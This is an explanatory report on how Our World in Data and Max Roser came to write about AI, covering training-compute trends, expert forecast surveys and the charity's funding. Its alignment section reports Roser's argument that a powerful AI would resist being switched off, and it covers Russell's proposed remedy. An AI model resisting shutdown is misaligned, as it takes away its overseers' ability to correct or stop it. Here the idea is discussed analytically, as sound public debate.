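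Anyone may reuse the team's own charts, data and code for free if they credit the source. The trustees want to keep the work open while protecting it and the data providers. Restricting access to the site would protect the content but defeat the charity's purpose. So far, the trustees' main step has been to find out how AI systems use the content. They also decided to focus on selecting the most important trends for readers instead of continually adding material.

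Because they couldn't predict what AI would do to publishing, they prioritized raising money that the charity could spend as it liked, an approach that had worked in 2020. Unrestricted donations and grants nearly doubled in 2025, from £1.26 million to £2.49 million, while restricted grants fell from £2.87 million to £1.94 million.

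## How Roser and his colleagues came to write on AI

Before 2022, Roser wrote mostly about problems that people already had figures for, such as poverty, child deaths and energy. In March 2022 he published two essays on disasters that haven't happened. In the first, he argued that people could do much more to make nuclear war less likely. Russia had invaded Ukraine a week earlier, which may explain the timing. The second, *The future is vast*, came out twelve days later. In his summary of it on his Our World in Data author page, Roser writes that if humanity avoids a large catastrophe, people today are living near the beginning of human history.

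That essay introduced readers to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. If most of the people who will ever live are still to come, the loss from a disaster that ended humanity would go far beyond the lives of those alive at the time. Some AI researchers think their technology could cause such a disaster. Roser began publishing essays on AI that December, but he doesn't mention longtermism in the three main ones. He writes about the next few decades and about his readers' children.

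### Why AI, and why in 2022

Roser gives his reason for writing about AI in *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, which Our World in Data published on 15 December 2022. He writes that a few entrepreneurs and engineers are deciding how AI will change everyone's lives, and will go on doing so unless the public becomes informed and engaged. This explains why he wanted to write about AI for general readers, but small groups had been building AI for decades, so it doesn't explain why he started in 2022.

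The availability of data probably had a lot to do with the team's decision to write on AI. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2023, Mathieu said that a subject has to be a big problem for the world and have enough good data to explain it. The team then gives priority to subjects that others cover badly. For a long time there would hardly have been enough data on AI. Then in March 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom went on to work at the research group Epoch AI, published a dataset on the computation used to train AI systems since the 1950s. By October, Our World in Data had turned their figures into several charts. Neither Roser nor Mathieu says that the dataset prompted the essays, but one of the three depends on it.

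The team also included Charlie Giattino, who knew the research on expert opinion and had co-authored a survey of AI experts, most of whom answered in the autumn of 2019. Forecasts were changing quickly. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores volunteers' forecasts, the expected date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2058 to 2040 between March and July 2022.

Mathieu described the planning in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Edouard Mathieu on Our World in Data* (October 2022). The team had been discussing for months how to introduce AI to readers who knew the site for COVID-19 and poverty and might find the new subject random. He didn't think they could open with AI safety, because most people wouldn't know what it meant. He compared the task to running a train from no knowledge of AI to what safety researchers know, with a stop at every station.

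He was also unsure what to put on the charts. Figures on training computation were useful to people who already followed AI, but he thought they would be a terrible way to introduce the subject to his parents. Counts of conference papers were easier to understand but showed little about what AI could do. There was hardly anything to plot for many risks to the long-term future, so much of the work would have to be writing.

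By the end of 2022 the team had published a topic page, 29 charts and five articles on AI. Three of the five articles are now dated February or March 2023, including the one on expert forecasts. That article probably first appeared earlier, because Roser says in it that he was writing in November 2022, and he refers to it in both of his December essays.

### Eight decades of training computation

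In *The brief history of artificial intelligence*, which Our World in Data published on 6 December 2022, Roser put decades of figures on AI in one chart, as he had done for poverty and child mortality. He first presents most of the same examples as Mathieu. Readers see computer-generated faces, from a grey blur in 2014 to photorealistic images a few years later, then jokes that PaLM, a Google language model, had explained correctly, and then the chart of training computation.

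Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers, and a petaFLOP is a million billion of them. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, took 470 petaFLOP to train, more than any system before it. Ten years later, PaLM took about 2.5 billion petaFLOP, 5.3 million times as much.

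To multiply by 5.3 million, a quantity has to double a little more than 22 times. Over ten years, that is one doubling every five to six months. For the six decades before 2010 the doubling time had been about 20 months, in line with Moore's Law, the long-run trend in computer chips. At that rate, ten years would have brought a 64-fold increase. (A footnote puts PaLM at 2.7 billion petaFLOP and then calculates with 2.5 billion, but the doubling time is almost the same either way.)

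The chart shows how much computation went into AI systems, and Roser uses it as a guide to how capable they are. He notes that capability also depends on algorithms and training data, and that the computation needed for any given level of performance has been falling. So a system with a hundred times the computation isn't a hundred times as good at anything in particular. He is also more confident in the text than in the notes. He writes in the text that there are no signs of the trends reaching a limit soon, but reports in a footnote that Epoch's researchers expected growth to slow to the pace of Moore's Law, most likely in the early 2030s.

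In discussing AI's future, Roser relies on Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated when AI could become transformative. She started with how much computation a human brain performs each second, then made several assumptions about how much training a machine would need to match it. One is that training would take as much computation as a brain performs in about its first 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation. In 2020 her central estimate was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and two years later she moved the date up to 2040.

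Both Cotra and Roser say the brain figure is very uncertain. If it is ten times too low, so is the training requirement. That would delay the date by only about 20 months if computation doubles every six months, though by five and a half years at the pace of Moore's Law. A bigger question, which can't be settled from the chart, is whether a machine with as much computation as a brain would have a brain's abilities.

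Cotra had estimated a 50% chance that transformative AI would exist by 2040. When the World Economic Forum (2022) republished the essay that month, its summary wrongly attributed the prediction to Roser and described the outcome as "likely".

Roser wrote in the essay that AI systems couldn't yet produce long, coherent texts, and wondered whether people would one day read a bestselling novel by an AI. His claim about long texts went out of date almost at once. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the week before the essay came out, and AI systems now write long, coherent texts every day. Roser had chosen a website over a book partly because an author can correct a web page, but when he edited the essay in October 2024, he changed only its grammar and layout. The claim was still there in March 2026.

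### What the experts expected

Roser's essay *AI timelines* (Our World in Data, 2023) starts from a survey that Katja Grace and her colleagues conducted in the summer of 2022. They asked AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Roser defines this as a machine, or a network of machines, able to carry out the range of tasks that humans can. Grace's stricter definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the 356 experts who answered gave a date before 2061, and 90% gave one within a century.

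Those 356 are about 8% of the 4,271 people Grace's team had contacted. In similar surveys, people who replied had differed only slightly from those who didn't in things like career length and citations. But researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, and comparing careers wouldn't reveal that.

Roser warns readers not to make too much of the answers. Experts on a technology aren't necessarily good at forecasting it, and he cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for 50 years and was flying two years later. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Some respondents had to say how many years it would take for human-level AI to reach a given probability, and others had to say how probable it was within a given number of years. An earlier edition of Grace's survey and the one by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which Giattino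 co-authored, both found that this difference changed the answers. Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed them much more.

| Survey | Wording with the earlier date | Wording with the later date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Asked for years: 2050 | Asked for probabilities: 2070 | 20 years |
| Grace, earlier edition | Asked for years: 2054 | Asked for probabilities: 2068 | 14 years |
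| Grace, earlier edition | Machines can do every task: 2061 | Machines can do every occupation: 2138 | 77 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so the two questions in the last row are nearly the same. Separate groups of experts answered them, and the group asked about occupations was small, but a gap of 77 years between the two averages still suggests that few of the experts had a settled view. This makes 2061 a poor forecast. Roser concludes only that most AI researchers consider very powerful AI a serious possibility within the lifetime of today's young people, and the survey supports that even if the dates are off by decades.

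He then compared the experts' forecasts with those of Metaculus and Cotra. In October, Mathieu had been reluctant to include a forecast by unidentified people on the internet, saying it would make no sense to most of the site's readers. Roser included one, but first explained who the forecasters are and why groups like theirs can be accurate. He also pointed out that the three sources were forecasting different things. The system Cotra forecast would change the world far more than the one on Metaculus, so their agreement on 2040 is weaker confirmation than it appears.

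Grace and her colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, and the date for a 50% chance moved up to 2047. They kept the question's wording the same, so it can't explain the change. Roser's description of the public debate is even more out of date. He wrote that most people hardly thought about the future of AI, and that discussions of politics and the economy often left it out.

### What Roser thinks is at stake

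Roser's essay of 15 December is the closest of the three to advocacy. He begins by explaining why people find it hard to take powerful AI seriously. Technology now changes within a lifetime, which it didn't for most of history, and people first met intelligent machines in films, along with vampires and zombies.

He then explains why he uses two terms for powerful AI. "Human-level AI" is easy to picture but misleading, because a machine that matched people at everything would already be far better at some things, such as memory and speed. It might also fail in ways no person would, and his example is a computer-generated photograph of a horse with five legs. "Transformative AI" avoids the comparison with people, since it refers to AI whose effect on the world would be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra quantified this as growth in world output of 20% to 30% a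 year, which would double the world economy in less than four years, compared with more than twenty at 3% growth. In Roser's view, human-level AI would be transformative, but AI could also transform the world without resembling a human mind.

#### Misuse and accidents

Some of the harms Roser describes had already happened. People had deliberately used AI for disinformation and mass surveillance. AI had also caused harm that nobody intended. In the Netherlands, an AI system wrongly flagged an estimated 26,000 parents for cheating on childcare benefits, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Roser expects both kinds of harm to grow as AI becomes more powerful.

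He also mentions mass unemployment and extreme concentrations of wealth, but only in half a sentence. This is surprising because he is an economist who had spent years working out why growth doesn't reach the median household, and he had more to add on these risks than on any other part of the subject.

#### The alignment problem

He spends much longer on the alignment problem, which is how to make a powerful AI system pursue what people want, so that it does not escape their control. He takes his account largely from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The worry is that people will give a machine a goal, perhaps a very good one, and it will cause harm while pursuing it because they left something out of the instructions. They can rule out the harms they foresee, but nobody can foresee them all. This could happen without the machine becoming conscious or malicious.

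Roser argues that a powerful AI would try to stop people from switching it off, whatever its goal was. It would know that they might do this, and that it couldn't achieve its goal afterwards.

This argument applies to a system that plans ahead, understands its own situation and has a fixed goal that it puts ahead of what people want. Roser doesn't spell out these conditions, and he moves from saying that switching it off "might" be impossible to saying what the AI "will" do. Russell himself thinks the conclusion is avoidable. In *Human Compatible*, which Roser cites, he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so would be evidence that it was doing something wrong. No one yet knows whether a powerful system can be built that way, so Roser's concern still applies, but as a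 risk that depends on the system's design.

#### The money for safety

Roser argues that far too little money goes into solving the problem of AI alignment. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that $10 million to $50 million was spent on alignment work in 2020, and compares it with that year's corporate investment in AI, $153 billion. He says corporate investment was more than 2,000 times larger. By the figures he cites, it was about 3,000 to 15,000 times larger.

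Neither figure is very solid. Ord's estimate comes from a footnote in his book *The Precipice*, projected from a figure for 2017. The $153 billion covers corporate investment in AI of every kind, much of which had nothing to do with the powerful systems Roser was worried about. A comparison with the budgets of the few companies trying to build such systems would have been fairer, and would probably still have supported him, because the gap is so large. Roser also concludes from the gap that a person who goes into such a neglected field has a good chance of making a difference.

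### Funders and editorial independence

Some of Our World in Data's donors worry about these risks. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who want to protect the long-term future, gave it a grant in 2020, and the essay on longtermism followed in 2022. In the 2023 session on the forum, a reader asked Mathieu whether the grant and the essay were connected.

Mathieu answered that the grant was unrestricted, that the team had spent it on developing the website, and that the essay was "entirely disconnected" from it. More generally, he said the team alone decides what to publish. Restricted grants pay for broad pieces of work, such as better content on democracy, and funders never review the results before publication. He did allow for an indirect link, in that Longview had given the money because it saw that the charity cared about humanity's long-term future, and the charity had published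 the essay out of that same concern.

A rule against interference can't do much about that link, because a donor who picks a charity that already shares its concerns has no need to interfere. Several members of the team, including Mathieu, were involved in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism has many supporters in the movement. Mathieu told Hear This Idea that Our World in Data is not an effective altruist organisation and that his colleagues' views on the movement varied. He was pleased that longtermists had found nothing distorted in the essay, though they were the readers least likely to object to it.

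Roser took his definition of transformative AI from Holden Karnofsky and his best-known forecast from Cotra. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also funds AI safety research and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). For more on the worst risks, he recommends a book by Brian Christian and an article by Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, but nothing by anyone who thinks the risks are overblown. In 2022 few people outside this circle had studied these questions in such detail, so Roser didn't have many alternatives. But a newcomer wouldn't learn from his writing that his sources came from such a small group.

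Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on AI risk for many years, gave Our World in Data $300,000 in 2024, too late to have influenced the essays of 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps him choose recipients, lists the gift as general support, so the charity could spend it on anything. It came through a committee that approaches organisations itself rather than taking applications. If all of it arrived that year, it made up between 5% and 6% of the charity's income. The same list includes $700,000 for Longview and $600,000 for Epoch AI, whose researchers collect the data on training computation that Our World in Data explains to the public.

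### The AI work since 2023

By June 2023 the AI content already had page views in six figures, and The Economist had reused some of Epoch's data from the site. Phillips Library, a university library, uses Roser's essay and its charts to introduce the history of AI in its student guide, *ChatGPT, AI, and Implications for Higher Education*. Mathieu was particularly happy that there had been no negative reaction, since AI could have seemed outside the site's usual range. His one regret was that the team had published just before ChatGPT made people curious about AI. He said they were now even more convinced of AI's importance and were working on an update.

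Roser has written little about AI on the site since then. His last article there on AI, from March 2023, is about investment. Over the next three years he wrote about polio, population growth, where to donate, extreme poverty and the end of forced labour.

His colleagues took over most of the work. Giattino regularly updated the chart of training computation with Epoch's latest figures, but the essay around it went out of date. In January 2025 the site published *Scaling up*, which argues that AI became more capable mainly because companies built larger systems, and less because of scientific breakthroughs. It extends the argument of Roser's first AI essay but isn't on his list of publications, so a colleague presumably wrote it.

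Our World in Data's topic page *Artificial Intelligence* credits Mathieu, Giattino, Veronika Samborska and Roser. Of the four, only Mathieu and Roser are still on the team. In November 2026 the page still gave Roser's original reason for covering AI, that too few people were deciding its future. Apart from *Scaling up*, every article on the page was one of the five from 2022.
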